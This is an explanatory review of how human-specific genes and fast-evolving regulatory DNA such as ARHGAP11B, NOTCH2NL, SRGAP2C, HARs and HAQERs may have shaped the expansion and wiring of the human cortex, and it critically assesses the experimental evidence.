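When Florio's team made *ARHGAP11B* highly active in mouse embryos, basal progenitors multiplied and the normally smooth cortex sometimes folded. But mice are a poor model for primates. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* reports that about 90% of basal progenitors in mice belong to a type that divides little, while in primates half are basal radial glia, which divide much more. The result was more primate-like in ferrets, which have folded brains. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that the gene markedly increased basal radial glia, prolonged neuron production and led to more upper-layer neurons.

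A later mouse line with more natural levels of the protein had a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons, and these differences lasted into adulthood. *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, a press release from MPI-CBG, the institute behind the study, reports that these mice also had more flexible memory and were less anxious, spending longer in the brightly lit centre of a test arena. Calmer mice may do better on some tests for reasons other than intelligence, so the behavioural result is weaker evidence than the anatomy.

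The marmoset is a small monkey with a nearly smooth cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) produced marmoset fetuses that carried the gene and its human promoter, the DNA that switches it on. The protein appeared only in progenitors, at levels similar to those in the human fetus. At 101 days of pregnancy, the fetuses had more basal radial glia, more upper-layer neurons, a larger cortex and folds that ordinary marmoset fetuses lack. Lancaster describes the increase in size as subtle but significant.

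This experiment largely answers the objection that earlier results depended on unnaturally high levels of the protein. It doesn't show what the extra neurons do, because the team studied only fetuses. Heide and Huttner explain that a larger cortex might have caused the animals to suffer, for example from seizures. The marmoset lineage split from ours about 40 million years ago, so the same gene might have a different effect in an ape.

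### The test in chimpanzee tissue

Fischer and colleagues addressed that problem with organoids, which are pieces of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across. They grew the organoids from chimpanzee stem cells for about seven weeks, then injected DNA into their cavities and used electric pulses to drive it into the apical progenitors. The DNA contained *ARHGAP11B* and a gene for a green fluorescent protein, which marked the cells that took up the DNA and their descendants. Control organoids received the green marker gene and carrier DNA without *ARHGAP11B*.

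| Days after insertion | Type of cell | Change in its share of the marked cells | Organoids (control, with gene) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basal progenitors | Doubled | 9, 9 |
| 4 | Basal radial glia | Nearly doubled | 10, 10 |
| 10 | Basal radial glia | Tripled | 5, 7 |
| 10 | All neurons | Fell by about 10 percentage points | 7, 11 |
| 15 | Upper-layer neurons | Rose | 6, 4 |

The temporary fall in neurons fits the proposed mechanism. A progenitor that divides into two progenitors produces no neurons in that division, but it leaves more cells to produce them later.

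The team also gave human organoids a shortened form of the parent protein that interferes with *ARHGAP11B*. Within two days, the share of basal progenitors fell by half, to about the chimpanzee level. The same treatment had no effect in chimpanzee organoids, which lack *ARHGAP11B*.

Disabling *ARHGAP11B* was harder because it is almost identical to *ARHGAP11A* where the editing tool has to cut. The team disabled both genes in cells from two human lines, then restored one or both. Compared with organoids that had both genes restored, those with only *ARHGAP11A* had fewer basal radial glia, while those with only *ARHGAP11B* showed no significant difference.

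The evidence does not establish Fischer and colleagues' conclusion that *ARHGAP11B* was indispensable for the expansion of the human cortex. The comparison of human and chimpanzee levels used one cell line per species, so it could partly reflect a difference between two individuals. The inserted gene also had a strong promoter that is always on. Organoids do not reproduce the later stages of brain development, and Heide and Huttner note that stress in the cells seems to impair their specialisation. Wieland Huttner's group and its collaborators did all of these *ARHGAP11B* experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

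Lancaster objects that although *ARHGAP11B* mainly adds upper-layer neurons, the upper layers make up no larger a share of the cortex in humans than in other apes. The human cortex seems to have grown in area rather than thickness. A larger pool of founder cells would fit this pattern better, because it would produce more neurons for every layer. In organoids, the earliest founder cells take longer to turn into radial glia in humans than in chimpanzees or gorillas, which gives them more time to multiply before neuron production starts. *ARHGAP11B* could still have contributed, but perhaps less than the organoid results suggest.

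*ARHGAP11B* supports the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, because it could produce more neurons from the same kinds of progenitor without any new type of cell or layer.

### NOTCH2NL and its neighbour

The *NOTCH2NL* genes also increase the supply of progenitors. They are incomplete copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene involved in signalling between cells. Humans have three versions that produce protein, labelled A, B and C. The proteins delay progenitors' change into neurons and make them more likely to renew themselves. Lancaster reports that when researchers disabled two of the genes in human organoids, neurons formed too early.

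Other apes also have duplicated versions of these genes. Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) used nearly complete genomes to find 26 *NOTCH2NL*-like copies in other apes, which they describe in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*. A family tree of the sequences suggests that the genes multiplied separately in humans, in gorillas and in the lineage of chimpanzees and bonobos. But only the human copies have lost four DNA letters near the end, and the protein needs this deletion to be stable. The team dates the protein-coding human copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago.

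Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, urge caution about the dates and the separate origins because similar genes can overwrite parts of each other (gene conversion). This makes two old copies look recently related, and copies within one species can resemble each other even if the original duplication happened in a shared ancestor.

*NOTCH2NLB* lies next to another human-specific gene, *NBPF14*, and the two may work as a pair. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) used a robot to inject RNA from one or both genes into single apical progenitors in mouse cortex. *NOTCH2NLB* alone increased the number of descendants per injected cell. *NBPF14* alone did not, but it changed the angle at which the cells divided, so more of their daughters left the cavity wall. After a day, 43%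 of the marked cells still touched the wall, compared with 66% in controls.

The team found similar effects in chimpanzee organoids. When both genes were active, basal progenitors became more numerous while apical progenitors kept renewing themselves. Extra apical progenitors add little to the cortex unless they also produce more basal ones, so *NOTCH2NLB* may have done little to enlarge the cortex without the neighbouring gene.

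### People who lack a copy

If one of these genes were essential, healthy people without it should be very rare. Lancaster checked a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people and found nobody who lacked working copies of *NOTCH2NLA*. But several people lacked *ARHGAP11B*, and others lacked *NOTCH2NLB*, *NOTCH2NLC* or *SRGAP2C*. She suggests that related copies may compensate in the *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2* families. That explanation is less obvious for *ARHGAP11B*, whose protein has an ending that the parent protein lacks.

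The people without *ARHGAP11B* are evidence against the claim that the gene is indispensable today, but not against the claim that it once helped the cortex grow. We can't tell from the database whether these people have slightly smaller brains. The method is also limited because most large projects sequence DNA in short fragments, which are hard to assign to the right gene when copies are nearly identical.

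Real and colleagues avoided this weakness by using long stretches of DNA. They examined 69 human haplotypes (a haplotype is one of the two sets of chromosomes a person inherits). All had *NOTCH2NLA*, but 23 lacked *NOTCH2NLB*. If a third of haplotypes lack the gene and pair at random, about one person in nine has no copy. But in those 23 haplotypes a second *NOTCH2NLA* has replaced *NOTCH2NLB*, so the total number of *NOTCH2NL* genes need not be lower. It is unknown whether the replacement can work with *NBPF14* in the same way.

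Evidence from patients is suggestive but hard to attribute to one gene. The part of chromosome 1 that contains the human *NOTCH2NL* genes is sometimes deleted or duplicated. Lancaster reports that 72% of people with the deletion have an unusually small head and 42% of those with the duplication have an unusually large one, but the region also contains many other genes. For *ARHGAP11B*, *Rho GTPase Regulators and Effectors in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a study in which 8 of 1,257 autistic patients had lost the gene, a figure that means little without the rate in other people. Two of the eight also had a new deletion in *SHANK2*, a gene strongly linked to autism.

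### SRGAP2C and the pace of synapses

*SRGAP2C* affects neurons after they have formed. It is an incomplete copy of *SRGAP2A*, a gene found in all mammals, that arose about 2.4 million years ago. The SRGAP2A protein normally limits the density of synapses and helps them mature (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019, *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*). The shorter SRGAP2C protein binds to it and blocks both functions, so neurons form more synapses, which take longer to mature.

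When researchers made *SRGAP2C* active in mouse cortex, they saw the same combination. Neurons matured later and had larger, more densely packed spines. Both changes resemble differences between human neurons and those of other species. The review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that *SRGAP2C* has a stronger effect than its sister copy *SRGAP2B*. It finds no sign that either gene is directly involved in microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is too small.

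Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, traced the input to the extra synapses to other neurons in the cortex, both nearby and in distant areas. In mice with *SRGAP2C* in all their cortical pyramidal neurons, touch or other sensory stimulation activated a different fraction of the upper-layer cells. These mice were also better at learning to tell sensory stimuli apart in a task that depends on the cortex. Using a computer model, the researchers suggested that stronger connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 could explain some of the changes in how the cells responded.

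These results are evidence against a pure scaling account. The wiring changed in a mouse-sized brain, so the change was not a side effect of larger size, as it might be in a larger brain. Schmidt and colleagues also note that *SRGAP2C* arose before the main increase in brain size in the human lineage, which supports the same conclusion.

But the evidence is limited. *SRGAP2C* increased connections within the existing layout of the mouse cortex, which is different from extending a particular tract, as happened with the arcuate fascicle. Better sensory learning in mice is also very different from language or reasoning. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports changes in both development and connectivity in monkeys that carry the gene, and monkeys are closer to humans than mice are. However, no experiment has tested what *SRGAP2C* does for human cognition.

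*SRGAP2C* is also unlikely to be the only reason human neurons mature slowly. Lancaster describes experiments in which human neurons matured faster when researchers made them switch earlier to the way mature cells produce energy, or blocked a set of proteins that hold back maturation. Those studies compared humans only with mice, so the mechanisms may be common to all primates.

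## Human accelerated regions

Most human genes have close counterparts in chimpanzees, so researchers have long suspected that many differences between the species come from when, where and how strongly shared genes are active. Enhancers, stretches of non-coding DNA, help control this activity. To find enhancers that changed during human evolution, researchers can look for human accelerated regions (HARs), which stayed nearly the same in other vertebrates and then changed quickly in the human lineage.

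### How researchers find them

To find human accelerated regions, researchers align the genomes of many species so that each DNA letter lines up with its counterparts. They keep the stretches that barely differ between species other than humans. They then use the family tree to estimate how many changes each stretch would have on the human branch at the same slow rate, and select those with significantly more. Capra, Erwin and colleagues (2013), in *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers*, applied this approach to non-coding DNA that is similar across mammals.

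Researchers have identified about 3,000 HARs, averaging about 260 base pairs in length, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). About 96% lie outside protein-coding sequence, and by one estimate almost half are enhancers. Together, HARs make up less than a thousandth of the genome.

"Accelerated" means that a sequence changed quickly in humans compared with its slow rate before. HAR123, for example, is 442 letters long and about 170 million years old, and nine of its letters differ between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 98.8% of their DNA, so an ordinary sequence of that length would have about five differences. Nine is remarkable mainly because the sequence has changed so little in other mammals.

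Selection for a new function is only one possible reason for a burst of changes. If a sequence stopped mattering to human ancestors, mutations that selection used to remove could build up. Biased gene conversion is another possible cause. When paired chromosomes exchange DNA during the formation of eggs and sperm, DNA repair tends to favour the letters G and C over A and T. Mutations to G or C can then spread through a population even if they provide no benefit.

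A high mutation rate is a less likely explanation for HARs. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) found that HARs mutate about as often as the rest of the genome. A larger share of the changes in HARs than in neutral DNA has become universal in humans. This is consistent with selection, but gene conversion can leave a similar pattern.

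Some of the rapid changes in HARs may have very little effect. Tan and colleagues found two HARs in *SMG6*, a gene that helps cells destroy certain RNA molecules. One of them, HAR53, lies in the protein-coding part of the gene. When the team gave human stem cells the chimpanzee version of HAR53, the cells destroyed RNA and formed neural progenitors about as well as before.

### Testing many sequences at once

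Researchers can compare the human and chimpanzee versions of hundreds of HARs with a massively parallel reporter assay, a method that Easterlin and Ahituv (2025) review in *Lineage-specific regulatory evolution*. They join each sequence to a weak promoter and a short DNA barcode, then insert the combined DNA into cells. If the sequence works as an enhancer, the cells make more RNA copies of that sequence's barcode. Counting these copies measures the strength of every sequence in a single experiment.

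One such experiment tested the human and chimpanzee versions of 714 HARs in neural progenitors from both species. It found 293 active HARs, of which about 158 (54% of the active HARs, or 22% of all those tested) differed in strength between the two versions. The species of the cells made little difference, so the differences in strength came mostly from the HARs' own sequences.

A reporter assay tests short sequences outside their normal place in the genome, and cultured cells may lack the conditions an enhancer needs. The choice of tissue also matters. In *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton*, only six HARs met the criteria for analysis, and none differed in activity. The assay can't show which gene an enhancer normally controls, or whether the change affects the brain.

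A HAR often regulates a gene other than the nearest one, because DNA folds and brings distant stretches into contact. *Human evolved regulatory elements modulate genes involved in cortical expansion* reports that only 26.3% of the genes in contact with a HAR in fetal cortex were the ones nearest to it. Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee neurodevelopment*, mapped these contacts in neural stem cells from both species. According to the review *So Fragile, So Human*, the study covered 1,590 HARs and 466 other enhancers with increased activity in humans.

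About 70% of the target genes were the same in both species. Genes whose activity in the brain is specific to humans were unusually common among these shared targets, but not among the targets found in only one species. HARs therefore seem to have mostly changed how enhancers act on their existing genes, rather than connecting them to new ones.

### HARE5 and the size of the cortex

HARE5 is an enhancer of *FZD8*, a gene for a receptor in the WNT signalling pathway, which helps control how progenitor cells divide. In 2015, Debra Silver's group at Duke University gave mice extra copies of the mouse version of the gene, controlled by either human or chimpanzee HARE5. National Geographic reported that progenitors with the human enhancer divided every 9 hours instead of the usual 12. Mice with the human enhancer had brains 12% larger in area than those of mice with the chimpanzee enhancer, according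 to Duke Today (2015).

However, the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the group did not control where the extra DNA landed in the genome. The location can change how active a gene is, and the extra gene copies could have exaggerated the effect.

The group's newer experiment avoids both problems. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version and left the *FZD8* gene in place. The mice had a significantly larger neocortex with more excitatory neurons. Their radial glia produced more radial glia early in development and more neurons later.

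The increase in size was modest. In comments on the first submitted version, published in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee put the increase in cortical size at about 6% and the increase in neurons at 12.5% to 21.9%. Another read the size increase as only 2–3%, and objected that the team had measured neurons as a share of all cells rather than counting them all. Silver called the changes "subtle", according to SciTechDaily's *4 Tiny DNA Tweaks That Supercharged the Human Brain* (2025).

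These mice also weren't compared with mice carrying the chimpanzee version, so they can't show by themselves what changed after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The stem cell experiments are better evidence on that point. Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* reports that human cells given the chimpanzee version produced fewer new progenitors, while chimpanzee cells given the human version produced more. The two versions differed at only four DNA letters, and Liu and colleagues found that the four human variants increased the enhancer's activity.

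The evidence about wiring is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues recorded brain activity in living mice and found that cortical regions acted more independently when the mice had human HARE5. They attribute this to the changed anatomy. A referee asked whether the mice might simply have lost some connections, which can't be determined from recordings of activity.

A second enhancer, HAR1984, also affects neuron production. *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer* (Mosti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chimpanzee organoids given the human version had more progenitors and neurons, while human organoids given the chimpanzee version had fewer. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex that was folded in places. But the human cortex is about as thick as that of other apes, so the mouse result is a poor guide to what the same change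 did in our ancestors.

### HAR123 and flexible learning

HAR123 is the other HAR that Tan and colleagues found in *SMG6*. When they deleted it from human embryonic stem cells, the cells became much worse at forming neural progenitors. Putting the chimpanzee or mouse version in its place restored progenitor production, so this function is probably much older than humans. But with either one, more cells stayed at an early stage than with the human version.

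HAR123 also affected which cell types the progenitors became. After four weeks, cultures without it had fewer neurons relative to glia. The human and chimpanzee versions produced different ratios, which suggests that a change in an enhancer could alter the proportions of cell types as well as their total number.

The effect on progenitors seems to depend on a neighbouring gene, *HIC1*. Restoring its activity in cells without HAR123 allowed progenitors to form properly again. In human cells, only the human version of HAR123 increased *HIC1* activity. Tan and colleagues caution that the chimpanzee version might still increase it in chimpanzee cells, because the proteins that bind to HAR123 there may have evolved alongside it.

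The comparison in living embryos provided weaker evidence. The team attached each version to a gene that produces a visible stain and injected the DNA into mouse embryos, where it landed at random places in the genome. The human version was active in the forebrain in five of nine stained embryos, and the chimpanzee version in one of ten (*p* = 0.05). In human stem cells, the two versions were equally strong.

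To test the "cognitive flexibility" mentioned in the paper's full title, the team compared 16 mice that lacked HAR123 altogether with 16 ordinary littermates. The mice without HAR123 learned a target's location as well as their littermates, but did worse when the cue to its location moved. They also had fewer neurons relative to glia in parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

This shows that mice need the enhancer for normal relearning. The team did not test mice with the human version, so the experiment doesn't show that the human changes increased flexibility.

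### HAQERs: fast change without a conserved past

A search for HARs can only find changes to sequences that were already stable. Human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs) are the parts of the genome that changed most after the split from chimpanzees, whether or not they were stable before. The usual threshold is 29 mutations within 500 letters, whereas an average stretch of that length has about three single-letter changes on the human branch. Many HAQERs arose from DNA that selection had not kept stable, so they may include entirely new enhancers.

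The first catalogue listed 1,581 HAQERs, and a second, based on more complete genomes, listed 3,268. But 525 regions from the first catalogue did not overlap any in the second. One reason is that both used a single genome to represent each species, so they counted some differences between individual people as differences between humans and chimpanzees.

Luo and colleagues revised the catalogue by aligning 20 complete genome sequences, eight from humans and the rest from other apes. They found 1,596 regions that had changed quickly before the sampled human sequences diverged. None of the human sequences were of African ancestry, so some of the changes may not be shared by all humans. Luo and colleagues expect this error to be small, because human populations separated recently compared with the split from chimpanzees.

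Unlike HARs, HAQERs have unusually high mutation rates. Luo and colleagues argue that mutation alone can't explain HAQERs, because an unusually large share of their changes has become universal among humans. They infer that selection favoured changes in many of these regions, though probably not all.

Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, tested what HAQERs do in their normal place in the genome. In cells from human fetal cortex, they found 50 of the original 1,581 HAQERs in accessible DNA, where regulatory proteins can bind. They silenced each one and measured the activity of nearby genes. Silencing 26 of them reduced the activity of at least one gene, but the count fell to 17 when the team pooled all its attempts to silence the same region.

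The experiment shows that human cells use some HAQERs, but it did not compare these sequences with their ancestral versions. Some of these sites may be older than the human changes, since 22 of the 50 were also accessible in macaque cells. The team found signs that selection had favoured some of the changes that gene conversion had spread.

### HAQERs and language ability

In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) asked whether variation in HAQERs is related to differences between people. They studied 350 children in Iowa who had taken 17 language and cognitive tests between kindergarten and fourth grade. For each child they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many common DNA variants. They took the estimates from a large study of cognitive performance and education,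 and calculated a separate score for variants in HAQERs.

The HAQER score correlated at 0.23 with a measure based mainly on repeating spoken sentences. Scores from the rest of the genome explained 3.7% of the variation in this measure, and adding the HAQER score raised this to 7.7%. The HAQER score was not significantly associated with nonverbal IQ, and variants in HARs had no comparable effect on language.

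With 350 children, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.13 to 0.33. The team also found associations in other groups totalling more than 100,000 people, but describes the effects as relatively modest. The tests varied between groups, and in the UK Biobank, a large health study, the team used a word-reading score instead of the original one. In a study of American children, the HAQER score was only just significantly related to recall of spoken words (*p* = 0.048). An earlier version of the paper, by Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2025), reports no association with reading or vocabulary in those children.

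The claim that the effect is specific to language is weaker than it looks. In the UK Biobank, the coefficient for nonverbal reasoning was 0.005 and not significant. The coefficient for educational attainment was 0.004 and significant, but that sample was 14 times as large. The nonverbal reasoning result could have missed significance only because its sample was smaller.

Differences among children also don't directly address the evolutionary question, because a change that everyone shares can't explain why some children repeat sentences better than others. The team came closer by studying rare variants that restore the ancestral DNA letter. In a large autism study, people with more of these variants in or near HAQERs were more likely to have a language disorder. But in Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, who was not involved in the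 research, says the regions may have originally promoted brain growth rather than language.

### From changed DNA to a changed brain

Many of the changes seem to adjust when and how strongly shared genes act, which can affect the brain in several ways. HARE5 and HAR1984 affect the number of neurons, and HAR123 affects the balance between neurons and glia. *So Fragile, So Human* describes a study that linked a variant in one HAR to the gene *SOCS2* and to the growth of the fibres that neurons use to connect.

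The locations of HARs fit the evidence about progenitor cells. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* reports that regulatory DNA characteristic of basal (or outer) radial glia overlaps HARs more often than regulatory DNA characteristic of apical radial glia does. But HARs are not specific to the cortex, since 36% of them overlap regulatory DNA in the developing cerebellum, according to *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development*.

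The number of changed regions is a poor measure of how much the brain changed. Using the same method for both lineages, Luo and colleagues found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees and 1,596 in humans, yet a chimpanzee's brain is about a third as large as a human's. The effects of separate changes may compound or cancel out. Twelve changes that each enlarged the cortex by 6% would double its size if their effects multiplied (1.06^12 ≈ 2), but a change in the opposite direction could undo any of them. The experiments with HARE5, HAR1984 and HAR123 each changed one region at a time, so they didn't test the combined effect of thousands of changes.
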